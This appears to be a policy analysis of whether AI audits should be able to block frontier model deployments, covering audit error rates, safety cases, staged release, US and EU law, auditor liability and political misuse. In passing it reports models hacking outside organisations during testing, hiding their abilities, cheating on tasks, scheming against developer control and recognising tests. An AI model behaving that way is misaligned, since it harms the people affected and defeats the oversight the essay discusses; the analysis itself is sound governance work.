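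A model can do harm before anyone releases it. Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) notes that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked outside organisations during testing. Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) reports researchers' warnings that companies often have not applied safeguards to the models they use internally. A veto over public release alone would not address these dangers, whereas Amodei's proposal also covers training and internal use.

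### What different error rates imply

Suppose developers propose to deploy 200 AI systems, of which 10 are dangerous. An audit catches 80 percent of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10 percent of the 190 safe ones. If the regulator blocks everything the audit flags, it stops 8 dangerous systems and 19 safe ones, and 2 dangerous ones get through. The audit classifies 179 of the 200 systems correctly, but most of the systems the regulator blocks are safe.

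Let H be the average harm prevented by blocking a dangerous system, and C the average cost of wrongly blocking a safe one. If only these costs count, blocking pays when

8H > 19C

which means that H must be more than about 2.4 times C. If a wrongful block costs $10 million on average, blocking pays if the average dangerous system would do more than about $24 million of damage.

Passing the audit is not always enough to justify release. In the same figures, 173 systems pass, of which 171 are safe and 2 are dangerous. Releasing them all does more harm than good if 2H is greater than 171C, which means H is more than about 86 times C. If H is less than 2.4 times C, the regulator should release everything whatever the audit finds. If H is between 2.4 and 86 times C, it should follow the audit, and if H is higher, it should demand better evidence even from systems that pass.

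| Dangerous systems caught | Safe systems wrongly flagged | Blocking flagged systems pays if H is above | Releasing the others pays if H is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 2.0 × C | 342 × C |
| 80% | 5% | 1.2 × C | 90 × C |
| 80% | 10% | 2.4 × C | 86 × C |
| 80% | 30% | 7.1 × C | 67 × C |
| 50% | 10% | 3.8 × C | 34 × C |
| 10% | 10% | 19 × C | 19 × C |

An audit that flags 10 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of safe ones doesn't help the regulator tell them apart. The regulator can then only release every system if H is below 19 times C, or block every system if H is above it. The share of dangerous systems matters too. If only 1 of the 200 were dangerous, an audit with the original error rates would block about 25 safe systems for each dangerous one, so H would have to be at least about 25 times C to justify blocking the flagged systems.

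Nobody knows how often AI audits of frontier models are wrong, because there is no collection of models known to be dangerous to test the audits on. Hall and Thompson measured part of the work by having AI models read records of other models' behaviour and look for misconduct. With false alarms held to 5 percent, the best model found nearly all the cheating on tasks and about 80 percent of the cases in which a model hid its abilities. Catching more meant more false alarms. But most of the hidden-ability cases came from models that researchers had told to underperform, and judging a whole deployment is harder than judging one record.

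The calculation leaves out the price of the audits, the delay to systems that pass, and any extra care developers take because they expect an audit. It also assumes that all dangerous systems are equally harmful. If the most dangerous models are the best at recognising tests, the 2 that get through could do more damage than the other 8 would have done.

### Who should have to prove what

One could argue that unreliable tests should not be used to block a deployment. A developer could be stopped from launching a model because of a scoring choice like METR's. Developers would also have reason to game a test with legal force. Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, told Axios that if every model scores 95 percent on a test, companies may be training on it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming, which probably means keeping some tests secret. A developer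 that failed a secret test would find it hard to challenge the result.

The opposite response is that a developer should not proceed if nobody can show its model is safe. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators halt development if tests reveal unacceptable danger, or if the developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests. One such assumption is that the testers have thought of all the main ways the model could cause a disaster. Barnett and Thiergart believe developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, so their rule could stop a lot of work at once.

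Developers could present their proof as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers in other safety-critical industries keep such a case up to date until they retire the system, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a frontier developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developer's control:

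- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
- Someone would notice if the model reasoned about it.

A conventional test before release addresses only the second claim. An auditor would need training records and monitoring logs to check the others.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes holding a future government-scale AI project to this standard even if the science is not yet advanced enough for a safety case. It cites the US nuclear regulator, which requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Reactor designers can estimate this from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable figures, so the same requirement could amount to a ban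 of unknown length.

The earlier calculation explains much of this disagreement. If an audit is worthless, someone who thinks H is 5 times C should release everything, while someone who thinks it is 1,000 times C should block everything. A person worried about delays to hiring software and a person worried about engineered pandemics can both be consistent when they draw opposite conclusions from the same weak tests. A law could put the burden of proof on the regulator for ordinary products and on the developer for the most dangerous frontier models. The EU's code of practice already moves slightly in this direction by requiring signatories to leave a safety margin for uncertainty when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

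### Conditions, stages and temporary holds

Regulators also have options between full release and refusal. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several, including giving a system less autonomy, referring decisions to a human and returning to an earlier version.

Conditional approval lets a developer release a model only for certain uses or with certain safeguards. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) shows why the conditions need to be specific. Google DeepMind had argued that scheming by its AI could not cause severe harm when Google used the AI internally. The argument assumed Google's own oversight, but RobotCorp, the customer in the paper's case study, would receive the model without that oversight. An approval based on that argument should therefore require customers to have equivalent controls.

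In a staged release, the developer starts with a few vetted customers and adds more if nothing goes wrong. This produces evidence from real use, where a model is less likely to detect signs of a test. It also limits the damage from dangers the audit missed, as long as that damage grows with the number of users. It gives less protection against harm that a single malicious customer could cause, and none once the developer has published the model's weights, which it can't take back.

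A temporary hold stops a deployment for a fixed period while someone investigates. In the example, the regulator could hold the 27 flagged systems and give them a second audit that is equally accurate and makes its errors independently. On average, it would then block 6.4 dangerous systems and only 1.9 safe ones. The other 17 safe systems would be delayed a few weeks instead of being kept off the market, but the second audit would miss 1.6 dangerous systems, which would be released. If both auditors used the same flawed method, the second would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

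Lawmakers must also decide what happens if the hold is due to end before the investigation does. If the developer may then go ahead, the regulator still has to prove that the system is dangerous. If the hold is extended, a slow regulator can delay the developer, as has happened to builders in England. Letting the deployment go ahead automatically seems reasonable for hiring software, but for a model that might help someone make a weapon, it would reward the developer for answering questions slowly.

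### Candour under a veto

Auditors get much of their evidence from the company, and a veto gives the company a reason to withhold it. When METR evaluated Sol, OpenAI told it about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company. METR found this reassuring, because a company that detects and reports such behaviour would probably notice worse. METR also welcomed the chance to develop outside evaluations without the "friction of a formalized oversight relationship". If any reported incident could stop a launch, a company might report fewer incidents or look less hard for them.

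Audits that rely on companies' voluntary openness have their own weaknesses. OpenAI had the legal right to block any of METR's conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, though METR says the company's review changed none of them. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on decisions. Some companies may be open with evaluators mainly because the findings can do them little harm.

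There is little direct evidence on how a veto would affect AI companies. The 737 MAX case fits the worry that companies would hide problems from an auditor who has one, since Boeing employees apparently did not tell the FAA about the catastrophic simulator result. A company's temptation to conceal problems, like an auditor's temptation to be lenient, depends on what it would lose by being honest and on the risk of being caught. A veto increases what the company would lose, so a law that creates one should also make concealment riskier.

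*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that evaluators with access to staff could compare what employees tell them with the company's formal account. The law could also make the penalty for hiding a dangerous result much heavier than the consequences of reporting it. A developer that reported a problem promptly might face a short hold while it made repairs, and one that concealed it might lose permission to deploy the model at all.

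## Who could lawfully hold the power to block

Lawmakers who want an audit to be able to stop a deployment must decide who holds the power to block it. They could require a private auditor's certificate before release, let a regulator decide after reading the auditor's report, or leave the system on the market unless a court halts it.

| Who decides | After a bad audit | Main legal difficulty in the United States |
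|---|---|---|
| Private auditor | The developer gets no certificate and cannot release the system | The government may not give a private body public power without supervising it |
| Regulator | The regulator approves or refuses the release | It must follow a fair procedure and may have to respect free-speech rights |
| Court, at an agency's request | The system stays in use until a judge halts it | The agency must prove its case, usually after release |

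The EU already lets private certifiers keep products off the market. American courts are much warier of private vetoes.

### Private bodies with public power

In 1935 Congress let the largest coal producers and their miners agree on wages and hours that would also bind smaller producers. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), objecting that Congress had let private companies regulate their competitors. Congress then had boards of producers propose minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that version in 1940. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) draws from these two cases the general rule that a private body may help the government if an agency supervises it and has authority over it.

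The arrangement can be lawful even if the agency rarely disagrees with the private body. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a nonprofit that estimates the cost of federal telephone and internet subsidies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses these estimates to set what telecoms companies must pay. Challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the estimates. The Court found the arrangement lawful because nothing the nonprofit recommends takes effect until the FCC approves it, however readily the FCC does so. The FCC also appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget and can reconsider any of its decisions from scratch.

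An AI agency with few specialists could therefore lawfully accept nearly everything its auditors recommended. This makes the arrangement practical, but an official's signature may then not show that anyone at the agency understood the report.

The litigation over Amtrak, the national passenger railway, also shows that a public body's commercial interests can limit the power it may lawfully hold over other companies. A 2008 law had Amtrak and a federal agency jointly write performance standards that affected the freight railways whose tracks Amtrak uses. An appeals court struck the law down in 2013 because it considered Amtrak private. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2015, since the government had created Amtrak, controlled its board and set its goals. The appeals court struck the law down again in 2016 because Amtrak had a commercial interest in how the freight railways used the same tracks.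 In 2018 it removed an arbitration clause so that Amtrak could not impose standards without the agency's agreement, and it let the standards stand. A company that both built and audited AI models therefore could not safely hold a veto over its rivals, even if Congress made it a public body.

The timing of government review also matters. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that disciplines American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. In 2024, an appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because it would have forced Alpine to close its securities business, which a later SEC ruling could not have reversed. The ruling was preliminary and covered only immediate expulsion.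 Blocking one AI model would rarely close a large developer, but it could easily ruin a start-up with a single product.

Courts disagree about how much review after the fact is enough. Congress let a private nonprofit write and enforce rules for thoroughbred racing under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026), an appeals court accepted the nonprofit's rulemaking, because the FTC can now change the rules, but struck down its enforcement powers. The nonprofit can investigate, search and fine without asking the FTC first, and its penalties normally take effect at once. Another appeals court had upheld the same powers in 2025, partly because the FTC can review penalties and could write a rule requiring the nonprofit to ask permission. The federal government has asked the Supreme Court to overturn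 the 2026 decision, and the request was pending in early September.

Berry (2026) argues in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that the directors of a private body with government power must be appointed in the same way as federal officers. Duncan's court rejected this argument for the racing body, which it considered private partly because the government does not appoint its directors. If Berry's view prevailed, an audit firm with a binding veto might need directors appointed by the president or a department head.

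### What would make an auditor's veto defensible

A certificate rule differs somewhat from the power to fine, because Congress itself would ban uncertified models and the auditor would only decline to lift the ban. A close precedent is *Texas v. Rettig* (2021), which concerned a rule requiring private actuaries to certify the rates states pay Medicaid insurers before the federal government approves the contracts. An appeals court upheld the rule because the certificate was a reasonable condition and the government still made the final decision. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, three justices objected that a private group had written the standards the actuaries applied.

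An American law would therefore be safest if it gave a public agency four powers over private auditors:

- The agency adopts the audit criteria and can change them.
- It reviews every refusal, which becomes final only when an official confirms it.
- It can redirect or stop an auditor's investigation.
- It can remove an auditor, including one with a stake in a competitor.

Congress could also require by law a short delay in a model's release, such as 30 days, while the agency reviews an auditor's refusal. The auditor would not have a true veto, because its refusal would be a recommendation that delays the release.

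The FDA already uses private reviewers in a similar way for some lower-risk medical devices. Accredited firms examine the application and recommend a decision to the FDA, which makes the final one. But the manufacturer chooses and pays the firm, so lawful supervision by an agency does not make an auditor financially independent.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

The government must also treat the developer fairly. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what someone stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and how much they would burden the government. A company that already has a licence usually has a stronger claim than a first-time applicant. An applicant's claim is stronger if the law says the regulator "shall" approve any system that meets the criteria.

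For hiring software already in use, a fair procedure would normally mean telling the vendor which requirement it had failed, showing it the evidence and letting it respond before the order took effect. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that New York could suspend a racehorse trainer before a full hearing when a drug test on his horse gave good grounds, but ruled against the state because the state did not guarantee him a prompt hearing afterwards. An AI regulator could similarly halt a model that was helping people make weapons, then hear the developer's case within days.

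A developer would struggle to contest a secret test, but *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) is a partial guide to solving this. The president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a naval site, and an appeals court held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to rebut it. An AI regulator could likewise disclose the scoring method and a sample of questions while keeping the rest secret, or let a second laboratory rerun the test.

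The person deciding must also be impartial. In 1973 the Supreme Court agreed that Alabama's optometry board could not decide whether to revoke the licences of optometrists employed by a large company, because the board's members all practised independently and might gain those optometrists' customers. An official with shares in a rival AI developer would have a similar conflict of interest.

A law could instead leave the decision to a judge. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, for instance, can ask a federal court to order the seizure of an imminently dangerous product. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, and an order issued without hearing the other side normally lasts up to 14 days. Judges are more insulated from the agency's politics, but few could assess a disputed test of whether a model hides its abilities. Unless the law says otherwise, the government also has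 to prove its case. Because the tests for frontier models are weak, a court would probably stop fewer releases than a regulator that could demand proof of safety.

### Free speech and export controls

A developer could argue that banning a model's release amounts to censorship. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required an export licence to publish encryption software online. An appeals panel sided with him in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. Publishing a model's weights also spreads information, and users may have a right to receive what a chatbot writes.

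The opposing argument is that a model does things as well as expressing ideas. In 2001 an appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did. A rule against models that can break into hospitals' computers is also aimed at what the models can do, and almost nobody reads model weights for their ideas. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The question is still open, but a ban based on hacking ability looks much easier to defend than one based on a model's political answers.

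If courts did treat model releases like films or books, the government could still review them, but under tight limits. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) requires a film censor to bear the burden of proof, decide quickly and go to court promptly. Approvals that came months late, as those from England's building regulator have, would probably fail that test.

Free speech is also relevant to the export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. Export law covers foreigners' access to technology, even inside the United States. Most decisions made under it are exempt from ordinary judicial review, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim. A government that used export law to require licences for AI releases in general would be stretching the law's purpose.

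Justice Brett Kavanaugh's concurrence in *Consumers' Research* describes a presumption that Congress has not given the executive branch power over questions of great political and economic significance unless it clearly says so. Kavanaugh applies the presumption to domestic matters, so the government would answer that export controls belong to foreign policy. That answer is stronger for a model that foreign hackers could use than for software that ranks American job applicants.

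### Refusal and appeal under the EU AI Act

Each EU state names a public authority to approve and monitor its notified bodies. The authority checks an applicant's independence, expertise and security, then informs the Commission and the other states. The body can begin work if nobody objects within two weeks, or within two months if it has no formal accreditation. The authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, and the Commission can investigate a body whose competence it doubts.

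A notified body that refuses a certificate must give detailed reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The body must also tell other notified bodies about the refusal, which makes it harder for the provider to find one that will overlook the problem.

Certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in regulated products. If a certified system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body sets a deadline for fixing it. If the provider misses the deadline, the body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate. Its response must be proportionate to the problem, and it must give reasons.

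The Act requires an appeal procedure against these decisions but does not specify who hears the appeal, how quickly, or whether a withdrawn certificate stays valid during the appeal. This is a serious gap for a small company with one product. The Act leaves these questions to national law and the notified bodies' own procedures, so two providers with the same complaint may be treated differently in different countries.

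The rules are clearer when a public authority orders a system off the market. The authority must state its grounds, tell the company how to challenge the order, and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it issues the order. In an urgent case, the authority can issue the order before hearing from the company.

### Certificates that protect instead of permit

Some American proposals avoid giving private bodies a veto by making certification voluntary and rewarding it. A state approves private "independent verification organisations", and a developer that passes their review gets some protection if someone later sues. An uncertified developer may still release its model. An early version of California's SB 813 took this approach, and the law firm Pillsbury told clients that certification might give them a defence in court.

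The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops that protection and makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. A state agency has until January 2028 to decide how organisations can qualify and lose their status. No developer has to hire one of these organisations. They may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, as long as the fees do not depend on the result.

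Suppose a developer expects to pay $30 million a year in damages, and an audit with the necessary safety improvements costs $15 million. Full protection from lawsuits would save the developer $30 million, so it would seek certification. If a clean audit only made courts somewhat more sympathetic and cut expected damages by 20 percent, the developer would save $6 million, less than certification costs. But full protection would leave victims without compensation when the auditor was wrong, and few developers whose victims rarely sue would seek certification to get it.

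Other states are considering related ideas. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, mentions a proposal in Ohio (HB 628) and a pilot programme in Connecticut (SB 5). The law firm Steptoe (2026) also lists two related Virginia bills.

The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would go further by licensing verification organisations and requiring large frontier developers to hire one twice a year. A federal centre would receive the results and could refer violations to the attorney general. The private auditor would supply evidence and public officials would enforce the law, which fits the private-delegation cases well.

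The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly outside audits of their compliance but offers them no reward for doing so. The bill gives state officials access to the audit reports. By July, the governor had signalled that he would sign it.

### When the auditor is wrong

An auditor with a veto can approve a dangerous system or refuse a safe one. Let L be what the auditor pays on average for wrongly approving a dangerous system, K what it pays for wrongly refusing a safe one, and p the chance that the system is dangerous. An auditor who cared only about these payments would approve when

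pL < (1 − p)K

If refusals cost the auditor nothing, K is zero and its financial incentive is to refuse every system that carries any risk. If it is immune from both kinds of claim, it has no financial reason to examine systems closely.

The public is better off with approval when pH < (1 − p)C, where H is the harm a dangerous system would do and C is the cost of wrongly blocking a safe one. The auditor will use the same threshold if L/K equals H/C, so the payments can be much smaller than the harm. If H is $1 billion and C is $10 million, the auditor should approve any system with less than about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. Setting L at $50 million and K at $500,000 would give it that incentive.

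The company-pays model upsets this balance. Suppose, as in the earlier example of an audit firm, that refusing would also cost the auditor an expected $5 million in future fees from the developer. With the same payments, the auditor would profit from approving systems with up to an 11 percent chance of being dangerous. To bring the limit back to 1 percent, L would have to rise to about $555 million, which is more than a specialist audit firm could pay, so liability is a poor substitute for removing the fee.

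Wrongful refusals are also harder to detect, because nobody can observe what a blocked model would have done. An overseer could recheck a sample of refusals as well as approvals. If it often overturned an auditor's refusals, that auditor could lose its fee or licence.

Existing law is uneven on whether oversight bodies are liable for their decisions. American courts generally hold FINRA immune from damages for its regulatory decisions. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. But after the Schmitt judgment, national law still largely decides whether victims of a careless medical device certifier can recover damages. When California business groups opposed AB 1405 in 2025, they wanted AI auditors to face legal consequences for negligence.

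*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) suggests a sensible middle course between full liability and full immunity for auditors. A baby had contracted polio from an oral vaccine that federal officials had licensed. American law usually protects the government from lawsuits over policy judgments, but the Supreme Court allowed a claim that officials had issued the licence without receiving required test data. An AI law could make auditors liable for skipping a mandatory test or hiding a result, while protecting honest judgments about ambiguous evidence. This would not compensate everyone harmed by a bad judgment, so the law would also need insurance or a public fund.

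### Political misuse

A government with blocking power could use it against a company for reasons unrelated to safety. It could delay a critic's model, approve a supporter's, or offer a quick decision in return for changes to a chatbot's political answers. Such abuse would be hard to prove if the tests were secret and the criteria vague.

In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) sees this danger in the federal testing process created in June, even though it is voluntary. The order does not require unclassified reports to Congress or give the government's own auditors a role. Days after it was signed, news reports said the administration had asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian federal testing body, to stop publishing its model assessments. Hickok contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where published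 criteria and reviewable records let outsiders check decisions. She also notes that the defence secretary boasted online that he had "kicked" Anthropic out of his department "forever". An official with that attitude should not decide alone whether Anthropic may release a model.

American law makes it hard to insulate private auditors from political pressure. More agency control makes an auditor's legal position more secure, but it also makes it easier for politicians to put pressure on the auditor. An independent commission might not solve this either. Kavanaugh argues in his concurrence that giving power to agencies outside the president's control raises "substantial questions" under the Constitution, and the SEC has already shown with the PCAOB how quickly a government can replace an overseer's members.

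Publishing the auditor's conclusions offers some protection even if the auditor isn't independent of the agency. If the law required the conclusions to be published with the official decision, the agency would have to explain why it blocked a model with a clean report or approved one with an alarming report. A judge could read the classified parts in private. The law could also let officials impose only a short hold on their own authority and require a court order to extend it.
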